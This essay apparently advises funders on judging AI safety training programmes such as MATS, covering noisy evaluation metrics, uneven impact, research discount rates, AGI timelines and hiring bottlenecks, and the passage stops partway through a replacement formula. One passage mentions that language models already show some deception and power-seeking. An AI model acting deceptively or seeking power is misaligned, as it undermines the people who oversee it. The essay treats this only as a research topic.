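Publication counts are easy to inflate. A team can split one result into three papers or add more names to each. If a paper has five authors from five programmes, all five programmes can claim it. Crediting each programme with a fifth of the paper would avoid counting it five times, but *What Does a Successful Postdoctoral Fellowship Publication Record Look Like?* (2018) notes that scientists don't agree on whether to divide credit this way, or on whether to exclude self-citations.

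Counting only papers at top conferences sets a higher standard than counting all publications. In its 2025 alumni survey, MATS found that 83 percent of respondents from cohort 6.1 had published something and 50 percent had a paper at a top conference. But conference reviewers can disagree widely. One paper by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, got scores of 3, 5 and 9 from its first reviewers.

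### Asking experts

An expert can judge work that is too new to have citations, but another expert may give the opposite answer. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to rate 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Each proposal received scores from four of them.

When one rater preferred one proposal to another, other raters agreed 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. The raters then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Across all revised scores, agreement with raters outside the pair was 49 percent, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement reached 68 percent only when the rater reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons.

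One model had written all the proposals in the same way, so they may have been harder to tell apart than real grant applications. Still, a funder who asks a single expert to choose between two projects should expect the answer to depend a lot on luck. Rating and discussion took about 40 minutes of expert time per proposal, or \$100 at \$150 an hour. That is much less than a fellowship place costs, but it produced a fairly reliable preference in fewer than one comparison in five.

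Mentors know their fellows much better because they work with them for months. MATS asks them to rate each fellow's technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors seem to form one overall impression and let it influence all four scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. A funder therefore can't treat high scores for research execution and technical skill as separate evidence.

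Mentors also tend to score generously. In an earlier cohort, mentors rated how keen they were for each scholar to continue their research, and 94 percent of scholars got at least 7 out of 10. One mentor said they felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Since nearly all scores fall between 7 and 10, a one-point difference may come from the mentor's scoring habits, and a programme could raise its average by recruiting more generous mentors.

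MATS also has reviewers score a research plan that each fellow writes. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between these scores and the mentors' ratings was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The reviewers' scores had about zero correlation with later publications. The reviewers may have been looking for something mentors don't rate, such as how much a project would reduce risk. A funder can't know which set of scores to trust without a later outcome to compare them with.

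### Jobs, organisations and work that leaves no record

An employer has more reason to judge a researcher carefully than someone giving a rating does, because the employer bears the consequences of a bad hire. Job offers also arrive sooner than citations. But the people who hire fellows often come from the same organisations as the fellows' mentors, and they may be hiring partly on the programme's reputation. A stronger résumé can also get someone hired without making them better at research. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

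About 10 percent of 631 MATS alumni, or roughly 63 people, have co-founded an AI safety start-up, and alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives. If the two figures cover the same organisations, each has roughly two founders. A funder who values new organisations should count those rather than their founders.

Founding an organisation can matter far more than taking a single job. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, which MATS alumni also founded. He says its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. Each counts as one organisation in the total.

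Ryan Kidd of MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that founders multiply their own effect by recruiting and training others. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he builds such organisations. One commenter expects many young founders to end up selling training environments to AI companies, and thinks this would do more harm than good. Kidd replied that he knew of two such companies, compared with around 150 organisations that promote safety. The number of organisations founded is easy to inflate, because anyone can register one in a few days. A more informative measure would be how many still exist after two years and have raised money from someone unconnected with the programme.

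Some valuable work is missing from all of these counts. A policy adviser may persuade a ministry to drop a badly written rule, or a company researcher may find a flaw that the company fixes without publishing it. A manager who makes five researchers 10 percent more productive adds half a researcher's output and may never write a paper. Funders can ask the people who used the work, such as the official who received the advice or the five researchers. These people may exaggerate, but asking them is better than counting papers, which would value all this work at zero.

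### When a few people produce most of the value

After the summer 2023 programme, MATS staff thought it plausible that one to five scholars accounted for most of its impact. They put off measuring this, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, because a scholar's impact is hard to judge until 3 to 12 months after the programme.

If impact is that uneven, results from a single cohort can be very misleading. Suppose one participant in 60 produces half of all the value, and the other 59 share the rest equally. If an ordinary participant is worth 1 unit, the exceptional one is worth 59, and the average is about 2. The chance that a cohort of 15 includes at least one exceptional person is:

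1 − (59/60)¹⁵ = 22 percent

The other 78 percent of cohorts average 1 unit per person, half the programme's true average of 2. A cohort with one exceptional person averages 4.9 (73 ÷ 15). No cohort of 15 averages close to 2, so a funder who looks at only one cohort will always misjudge the programme's average.

Suppose another programme produces exceptional people at twice the rate, one in 30. A funder compares the two programmes by counting the exceptional people in one cohort of 15 from each. The better programme comes out ahead only 33 percent of the time, and the worse one 14 percent. They tie 53 percent of the time, usually at zero.

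The chance of including at least one of these one-in-60 people rises slowly with the number of participants. It is 81 percent for a cohort of 100, about the size of a MATS cohort, and reaches 95 percent at about 180 participants. A small bootcamp with cohorts of 15 would need 12 of them to reach that number, which could take several years.

The problem is smaller if impact is spread more evenly. If the exceptional person produced a fifth of the value instead of half, a cohort without one would fall about 19 percent below the true average instead of 50 percent. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth in AI safety. Until then, a funder shouldn't drop a small programme because of one weak cohort, or assume that a programme with one famous alumnus will produce another.

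### Predicting who will do well

Programmes could avoid much of this if they could spot exceptional people in advance. Lawrence Chan argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that interviews, first impressions and even work trials are poor guides to how good a new researcher will become. After reading it, an anonymous senior researcher sent him ratings of 60 junior people they had met who already wanted to work on AI safety. The researcher had guessed how promising each person seemed when they met and rated how promising each seemed now.

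On a ten-point scale, the average change in ratings was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The average was small because increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of a change, is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8.

How well the early ratings predicted the later ones depends on how spread out the ratings were, which the researcher didn't report. A typical change of 1.37 points would imply a correlation of only about 0.06 if both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, and about 0.58 if both had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Either figure may be too high, because the researcher guessed the early ratings afterwards and may have remembered successful people as more promising than they had seemed.

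The researcher's first impressions were partly right. People who had seemed most promising usually stayed promising or slipped a little, but the two who now ranked highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

MATS has much more data. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and around 120 received offers. The general findings in MATS (2026), an analysis of its selection process, support Chan's view. In each of three cohorts, applicants' scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Coding skill may still matter, because mentors may have taken weak coders only when they had other strengths, which would hide the test's value among the people admitted.

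In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything staff had recorded about fellows' applications together explained 8 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort, 34 percent in the next and 26 percent in the third. MATS summarises this as less than 25 percent, although two of the three figures are higher. Some of the explained variation is due to chance. With 55 fellows, as in the third cohort, seven predictors unrelated to the ratings would be expected to explain about 13 percent (7 ÷ 54).

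Predicting publications went somewhat better. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, MATS's model picked the right one 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the cohort. The model was tested on the same fellows it was fitted to, so it would probably do worse with new ones. Previous publications helped most in the later cohorts, which suggests the model was partly identifying people who already knew how to publish.

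Medical schools have had similar trouble. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied programmes that train people as both doctors and scientists, and found that no measure in the applications predicted how students did in the programme or how much research they did later, even when comparing only the top and bottom fifths. As with MATS, these students had presumably all been strong enough to get in, so the result is weak evidence about the people the schools rejected.

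Applications therefore seem better for ruling out people who are unsuited to research than for ranking the rest. MATS similarly calls fine distinctions within the top fifth "largely guesswork". This is a problem for a funder who hopes to pay only for the one participant in 60, or who relies on estimates like the Center for AI Safety's, which assume that researchers ten times as able as average are easy to pick out. It also means a programme may need to admit many ordinary participants to get one exceptional one.

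### Disagreement over which research helps

All of this assumes that people agree on what good research is. MATS says in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* that defining it is "very complicated". Kidd gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers still disagree about whether it has made AI safer or more dangerous.

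People can disagree widely about quality, as in the argument about MATS in the comments on Kidd's essay. Kidd says MATS's standards have risen with every programme. He points out that the acceptance rate fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and says that coding scores, placements and mentors' ratings have all improved. His critic finds it obvious that the typical participant has got worse, and claims that half of participants now can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd thinks that claim is false.

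Kidd's evidence is inconclusive. A lower acceptance rate may only mean that more people applied, and the coding test doesn't predict mentors' ratings. MATS later found that those ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6.0 to 9.0. But Kidd's critic offers only an impression.

Kidd and his critic agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Kidd accepts that MATS has moved from theory towards experiments, and that fellows now spend more time on machine learning and less on reading about strategy. He thinks this is good, but his critic puts little value on extra machine-learning skill and thinks it mostly helps people get jobs at the companies that create the risk. Another commenter says MATS has dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. More data on fellows' careers wouldn't resolve this, because the two sides would value the same careers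 differently.

MATS has to weigh conflicting judgments whenever it chooses mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and between them asked for 223 scholars, but MATS expected to have only 80. *MATS mentor selection* describes how MATS sought opinions from experts with a range of perspectives. Averaging such opinions can be misleading, because a mentor whom half the experts rate 9 and half rate 1 gets the same average as one whom they all rate 5. A funder who agrees with the experts who gave the 9s should much prefer the first mentor.

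People also change their minds about their own research. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, Chan writes that most of his work on one topic was "basically useless". An evaluator who asked him at the time would probably have got a different answer.

Two funders can therefore agree on every fact about two programmes and still rank them in opposite orders. Suppose each programme costs \$1 million and they add the following years of research, with each year of experimental work worth 1 unit:

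| | Experimental years | Theoretical years | Value if theory is worth 0.2 | Value if theory is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 20 | 5 | 21 | 45 |
| Programme B | 4 | 12 | 6.4 | 64 |

A funder who gives theory a low weight gets more than three times as much value from A as from B, while one who gives it a high weight gets about 40 percent more from B. Neither needs an exact weight to choose. The programmes are equally valuable when 20 + 5w = 4 + 12w, where w is the value of a theoretical year, so w is about 2.3. A funder who is confident that theory is worth less than that should choose A.

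The funders disagree more sharply if one of them thinks some safety research does harm, for example by helping companies build more powerful models sooner. If that funder values an experimental year at −0.5 and a theoretical year at 1, A scores −5 and B scores 10. A would then be a worse grant for that funder if it placed more participants in experimental work.

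## How the timing of research changes the comparison

A new research fellow can be working on AI safety within about six months. A student who applies for a doctorate in autumn 2026 will usually start a year later and finish around 2032. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warned people leaving programmes such as MATS about the wait between applying and starting. Even if the fellow and the student end up doing equally good work, a funder has to decide how much the delay matters.

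The research discount rate is how much less a year of research is worth if it begins a year later. At 20 percent, research done t years from now is worth 0.8ᵗ as much as the same research today. One research year today is then worth about six that begin in eight years, roughly when an American undergraduate now halfway through a degree would finish a doctorate (1 ÷ 0.8⁸ = 6.0). For someone who thinks research gains 20 percent a year in value, a research year today is worth only 0.23 of one that begins in eight years (1 ÷ 1.2⁸).

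Fellowships and doctorates lead to research several years apart, so the discount rate can decide which ranks higher. But changing the rate had little effect on the ranking of most of the four student programmes that the Center for AI Safety modelled. The exception was the student group, which included doctoral students and came first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

### Why a year's delay might cost 20 percent

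In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the Center defends its 20 percent by arguing that many subfields of machine learning grow exponentially at first, and that someone who joins a field of 3 researchers can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. The modellers think mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, might now have 20 percent more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. They also find 30 percent a year plausible, and would go higher if they expected powerful AI sooner.

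This is a good argument for hurrying the first few people into a new topic. It is weaker for the 301st person, whose late arrival doesn't delay the topic's growth by a year. Most doctoral students and fellows join existing topics, so 20 percent is probably too high for them if early growth is the only reason for it.

The opposite view is that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts than researchers have today. In 2023 the Center replied that language models already showed some deception and power-seeking, which made them useful small-scale examples, and that tests of model behaviour would carry over to new kinds of system. But it expected work on deception and power-seeking to become more relevant once language models commonly acted as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. They now do, so by the Center's reasoning that work is worth more in 2026 than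 in 2023.

Both effects can operate at once. If each year of delay cuts the value of research by 20 percent through lost influence and raises it by 10 percent through better models, the combined effect is to multiply the value by 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, a net discount of 12 percent a year. A funder could reasonably use a higher discount rate for tests of current systems than for theory that may not be used for decades.

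### Two careers compared

Suppose one person starts research in six months and another in year five, after a doctorate, and both stop in year 30. At 20 percent, the value of a career in present-day years is:

discounted years = (0.8ᵃ − 0.8ᵇ) ÷ 0.223

Here a is the year the research starts and b is the year it ends. The 0.223 is −ln 0.8, which spreads the yearly discount evenly over the year.

| Discount rate | Start in six months | Start in year five | Ratio |
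|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 20% a year | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 30% a year | 2.3 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

With no discount, the doctorate takes up 4.5 of 29.5 equally valuable years. With a discount of 20 percent a year, it removes almost two-thirds of the career's value, because the earliest years are worth the most. If the value of research instead grew by 20 percent a year, the late start would remove less than 1 percent, since nearly all the value would come at the end of the career.

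The table undervalues the doctorate, though, because it counts the student's five years as zero and treats the other person as fully productive after six months. Alex Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, argues that a doctorate is usually more like a junior research job than extra school, although American ones often begin with a year or two of classes. He mentions a paper that Collin Burns, an alignment researcher, produced in the second year of his doctorate. People who skip the doctorate also spend their first years learning.

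Correcting for both reduces the early starter's lead from a factor of 2.7 to about a quarter. The five years of the degree contain 3.0 discounted years. If a student's work is worth a quarter of an experienced researcher's, that adds 0.75 and brings the doctoral career to 2.2. If the early starter works at half productivity until year five, their total falls from 4.0 to 2.7. The doctorate would be ahead if it made the person's later research at least 35 percent more valuable. Under the Center's harsher weights, which count a student's hour mid-degree as a twentieth of a scientist's, the improvement would have to be about 76 percent.

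### How soon human research might stop mattering

A late start is also risky because AI may overtake human researchers before the student graduates. In the simplest model, the chance of this is the same every year. If it is 10 percent, then with the 20 percent discount, each year of delay multiplies the value of research by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The careers in the table would then be worth 2.6 and 0.6 years. If the funder's discount rate already includes this risk, this calculation counts it twice.

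Among groups that publish their methods, the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has the shortest forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He thinks there is an even chance that by then an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later update shortened the group's timelines slightly again. A student who starts a degree in autumn 2027 would not have begun the second year by mid-2028.

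An automated coder wouldn't end human research, because someone would still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. Kokotajlo's date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is a better guide to when human research might end. *Broad Timelines* (2026), by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, gives Kokotajlo's median for such AI as 2030, around the middle of the same student's doctorate. Ord's own median is 2038 for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

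At the slow end, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expects artificial general intelligence in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, expect it in 2047. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the panel thought 80 percent likely. Someone who graduated in 2032 would have 18 years of research before 2050. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on three earlier benchmarks, which is a reason to think 2050 is too late.

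Users of the forecasting site Metaculus fall in between. In February 2026 they gave a 25 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

The next table applies these medians to a five-year doctorate that begins in autumn 2027. For each median, it uses a matching constant yearly chance of reaching the milestone. Human research counts at full value until the milestone and at zero afterwards, with no other discount.

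| Forecast and median | Chance that research still matters in 2032 | Expected research years, starting in six months | Expected research years, starting after the doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2030 | 31% | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Metaculus, 2033 | 56% | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Ord, 2038 | 73% | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2050 | 86% | 19.3 | 15.1 |

Under Kokotajlo's median forecast, waiting for the doctorate preserves about a third of the expected research years, compared with almost four-fifths under the experts' median. The rows are only roughly comparable because each forecast concerns a different milestone, and human work might still have some value after any of them.

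Even in the first row, the doctorate keeps some value, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive after the median date. Lawsen illustrated this with the Metaculus forecast of early 2023, when the median was July 2027. Forecasters still gave a 41 percent chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9 percent chance that it already existed. A six-year delay therefore kept 41 ÷ 91 = 45 percent of a career's value, and was worth accepting if it made the person a little more than twice as effective.

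A reader replied that this treats every year before the milestone as equally valuable. The reader estimated that if the AI safety community is still growing by 10 to 20 percent a year when the danger arrives, a year spent building it now is worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year spent building it a decade from now. Compounding those growth rates over a decade gives 2.6 to 6.2, so 10 looks too high, but the objection still matters for routes that train future trainers. Lawsen answered that a doctorate mostly replaces someone's least experienced years, and that research leads may become more valuable as more juniors who need direction join the field.

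### Which work should come first

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) begins with a reason to wait, which Ord calls nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so someone who starts decades early may work on the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway.

Other effects favour starting early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens, and the younger someone learns a skill, the longer they can use it. Recruiting can produce far more labour later than it uses now. Some research also has to be done in stages, so adding people at the last minute doesn't help much, though Ord was least sure about this effect. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times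 as much.

In 2014 this was a strong argument for paying for doctorates, which build skill, and for programmes that recruit. But Ord assumed most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. He recommended putting more into training and growth "over the next decade" and moving towards research on specific risks after that. That decade ended in 2024, so on his original schedule a funder in 2026 should already be shifting towards people who can do research soon.

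Ord still sees value in slow projects. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says transformative AI is likely a decade away. In *Broad Timelines*, he says people worried about AI probably undervalue projects such as doctorates and training students. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for timelines.

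A reader of *Broad Timelines* agreed that the dates are uncertain but thought most people should still plan for early ones. They put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. Early scenarios are also more dangerous, fewer people are preparing for them, and work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI takes longer. For training, this favours fellowships, because a fellow can still take a doctorate later.

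Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says that whether to build skills before trying to help depends on age. He thinks ten years of working up through government could make a new graduate 10 to 100 times more able to help. At a 20 percent yearly discount, a ten-year wait has to make someone 9.3 times more effective to break even. If there is also a 10 percent chance each year of being too late, it has to make them 27 times more effective. A tenfold gain would justify the wait only without that added risk, but a hundredfold gain would justify it either way. Established professionals have less to gain from waiting, so Todd thinks they can concentrate on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early.

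### AI systems and junior research

Some junior research work is already losing value. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. According to Todd, Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60 percent chance that AI will automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. Both companies sell these systems, so a funder should give more weight to what employers are doing than to the companies' claims.

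In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors because they could spot badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and someone later had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones.

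Employers still mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years. These are impressions from a small set of interviews. When a reader asked whether MATS's similar predictions from 2024 had come true, the author said nobody had formally checked, but thought they had been right about the direction of change.

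Suppose AI halves the value of everything the two people in the worked example do before year five but doesn't affect their later work. The early starter's total falls from 2.7 to 2.1 and the doctoral student's from 2.2 to 1.8, so the early starter's lead shrinks from about 23 percent to 14 percent. The automation of junior work is therefore a weak argument against doctorates as long as senior work keeps its value. If AI also takes over senior work by 2032, the doctorate loses most of its return.

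### When a doctorate still pays

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* estimates that it takes around five years to learn to lead research. Spending that long on training makes little sense for someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but someone who expects it in ten would have five years left to lead research. Those years are more valuable because the field is short of people who can supervise others. A doctorate is also normally required to become a professor, and professors can train students for decades if transformative AI is that far away.

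*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctorate in technical AI safety, accepts that the freedom to try ideas and watch them fail builds research taste. It also says a doctorate can add credibility in governance. But the managers MATS interviewed said governance candidates most lacked direct government experience, so a funder who wants more officials may do better to pay for government placements.

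The same essay's objections to a PhD include that students have little computing power and no access to unpublished models, and that few of their papers change what companies do. In the discussion, the author called the lack of computing power a "medium-sized deal", since students can still do interpretability, build benchmarks or test ideas on small models. The larger objection is the commitment of three to seven years. The author had planned from the start to reconsider partway through, and is glad to have left.

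Lawsen notes that leaving a doctorate is easier than joining one late, so a student whose view of timelines changes can switch to other work. Funders can make that easier by letting students use the rest of their grant to move into a research job. They can also favour shorter degrees. In the worked example, a three-year doctorate that trained someone as well as a five-year one would be worth 2.8 discounted years instead of 2.2, slightly more than starting research straight away. But students on three-year programmes have often spent a year or two on a master's degree first, so the comparison holds only for people who already have one.

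## Mentors, jobs and replacement

A fellowship's head start over a doctorate is worth much less if its graduates then wait a year for a job. A funder can't tell from a programme's past results whether they will have to wait. Suppose a fellowship trains 100 people and 60 of them get research jobs, filling every junior job available that year. The next year it trains 120 people, but again only 60 jobs are available. Its placement rate falls to 50 percent, which still looks respectable, but the extra 20 places have added nobody to the field.

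### From mentor to salary

A trainee first needs a mentor, who teaches them to do research and later vouches for them. Then an employer has to have a post, which for a junior person usually means that a senior colleague has time to supervise them. Somebody also has to pay the salary. The scarcest of these sets the number of people who start work:

people who start work = the smallest of (people trained, posts with a supervisor, salaries available)

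In a hypothetical year, programmes prepare 300 people for junior research jobs, senior staff can supervise 120 of them, and funders will pay 150 junior salaries. So 120 people start work. A donor who spends \$2.5 million on 50 more fellowship places, at \$50,000 each, would not increase that number, although employers may choose slightly better people from the larger pool. If the donor instead helps eight experienced researchers move into the field, and each can supervise four juniors, there would be enough supervision for 152. Only 150 would start work, because funders will pay only 150 salaries, and adding more supervisors would not raise that number.

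Salaries cost more than training. Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for AI evaluation, alignment and related work, found that about a third of its open roles published a salary, and the median range among those was \$210,000 to \$325,000. These are company jobs, and a year's salary in that range is at least four times the cost of a \$50,000 fellowship place. Non-profits probably pay less.

Foundations also need staff to approve grants. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. They give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year and are too busy to consider every promising project. A new research group can therefore go without salaries even when a foundation has the money to pay them.

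### The shortage of supervisors

Employers who spoke to MATS Research in late 2025 mostly described a shortage of supervision. John Teichman, who conducted all 23 interviews, found that technical organisations had talented junior applicants, and sometimes the money to hire them, but too few senior people to manage them. So they hired only people who needed little supervision, and relied above all on recommendations from researchers they trusted. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. Frontier companies also tended to have their existing engineers build safety research into products, which left few of those jobs for fellows.

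MATS chose the interviewees, spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work, and reported impressions instead of counting answers. It trains juniors for these same employers and was asking for donations when it published the findings. The reported shortage of supervisors is still more believable because it weakens the case for funding MATS to train more juniors. The report's claim that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring deserves more caution because it helps that case.

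The fellowships themselves are less clearly short of mentors. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows per cohort, and Ryan Kidd says that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. But would-be mentors have asked for far more scholars than MATS could take. Kidd also says that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent of applicants for winter 2026. So MATS has plenty of would-be mentors, but it lacks either mentors it considers good enough or places to give them. Funders can pay for more places fairly easily, whereas good mentors take years to train.

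MATS's selection records for summer 2026 give a rough idea of how much it could have grown. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants, of whom 804 got as far as applying to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. So MATS could have made up to 50% more offers without going beyond the applicants its mentors had ranked. The counts don't show whether those mentors had time for another fellow, or how many people on the waiting list got in after someone else declined.

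### How many people are competing

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026. Kairos gives the same range for research fellowships, though both figures may come from the same count. The total probably includes many part-time participants, since Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people into the current round of SPAR, its part-time program. It may also count people twice if they move from one fellowship to another, as some alumni in Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* did.

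There are far fewer advertised jobs than fellows. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers AI safety and security roles on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Of these, 1,571 called for research skills, or about 520 a year. That is roughly one research posting for every four or five of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows.

That ratio may exaggerate the competition. Employers fill many posts without using this board, a single posting can lead to several hires, and some fellows go back to a degree or an old job. The ratio also compares a three-year average of postings with the number of fellows expected in 2026. The trend in postings is hard to interpret because 80,000 Hours' staff have got better at finding jobs to list, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*.

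Competition may be worse for beginners, though, than the ratio suggests. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected 69 open roles from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 percent, or about four roles, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had senior titles. Eleven roles stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. Most of the remaining titles did not indicate seniority, so some of those jobs may also have been open to beginners.

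Acceptance rates understate a person's chance of getting a place somewhere, because people apply to several programmes. This weakens the case for quoting them, as is often done, as proof that good applicants are going to waste. Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and MATS made offers to 5.7 percent in summer 2026. If 2,000 places each attracted 33 applications, programmes would accept 3 percent of 66,000 applications. But if each person applied to four programmes, there would be only 16,500 applicants, and about 12 percent of them would get a place.

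Application counts also include many people who could never do the work. GovAI's *Hiring Associate*, a job advertisement, describes the task of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications. A funder can't tell from that ratio of one in 500 whether the 31st candidate was nearly as good as the 30th or unable to do the work.

Despite all these applicants, Żurek found in her own research, which she had not yet published, that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Someone who has worked with ML4Good gave the example of a bootcamp that could take 25 people but runs with 15, because only 15 of its 100 applicants meet the standard. Money for ten more places would then pay for either empty places or weaker participants. But growth doesn't always lower the standard. The Pivotal fellowship went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and a commenter on *Should I apply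 to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship* guessed that the last person admitted was about as good as before, because interest had grown too.

### Researchers and everyone else

Kairos argues that the field has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. By generalists it means people who run programmes, manage staff, recruit, make grants or found organisations. It bases this on its own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior people over six months. In its experience, a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist job often attracts zero to five, even when hundreds apply. Kairos counts about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300 fellows in 2026.

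Kairos had a programme to promote when it published this argument in April 2026. It was inviting applications for the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists that it runs with Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Kairos's own growth also shows how much easier it can be to add trainees than jobs, since SPAR, which costs little per extra participant, has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over.

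Clay made a related case in 2025, after about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for non-researchers, and none of those accepted more than 2 percent of applicants. He thinks the research fellowships filter out people who would be better at other work. For example, someone at the 94th percentile in research might be at the 99th in government or advocacy, but wouldn't get into a research fellowship and might conclude that the field had no use for them. Clay had spent six months applying to fellowships without success, so he knew the problem well but was not neutral.

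A reader with long hiring experience disagreed with part of this. They had taught researchers to manage people, but said they couldn't teach a professional manager enough of the technical subject to set priorities. If that is generally true, research fellowships also supply some of the missing managers.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 people who run leading organisations. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several thought that, except in technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship gave enough background to talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience. BlueDot came first among the respondents' recommended ways to prepare, ahead of the Talos Fellowship and MATS (80,000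 Hours, *Survey results*, 2025). A cheap course may therefore be all the extra training an experienced civil servant needs. However, 80,000 Hours exists to encourage people into these careers, and its summary doesn't give the number of respondents who chose each answer.

The job postings fit this picture fairly well. About 57 percent did not list research among the main skills. Żurek found that 52 percent of 349 leadership posts called for management and only 9 percent for research. Yet if Kairos's counts are right, only about one fellowship place in eight prepares people for non-research work.

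However, job postings measure only demand, and a shortage also depends on supply. Nearly half the postings at frontier companies called for information security skills, which people can learn in ordinary technology jobs. Organisations can also hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. Roles that need both experience and a good knowledge of AI safety, such as head of operations, are harder to fill. Żurek heard that employers usually have to choose between junior candidates who share the mission and senior ones who don't.

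These accounts overlap more than they seem to. Żurek had been in the field for four months, on a fellowship track for people who want to build the field, and acknowledges relying heavily on MATS and on staff at Coefficient Giving. All the accounts depend on what employers say they need. Employers may ask for senior people because they are scarce, or because any employer would prefer someone who needs no help.

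### The replacement calculation

When a graduate takes a job, the field gains a whole researcher only if nobody else suitable would have filled it. Often somebody would have, which evaluators call replacement. Allowing for it gives:

net gain per place = e × (1 − r × q)

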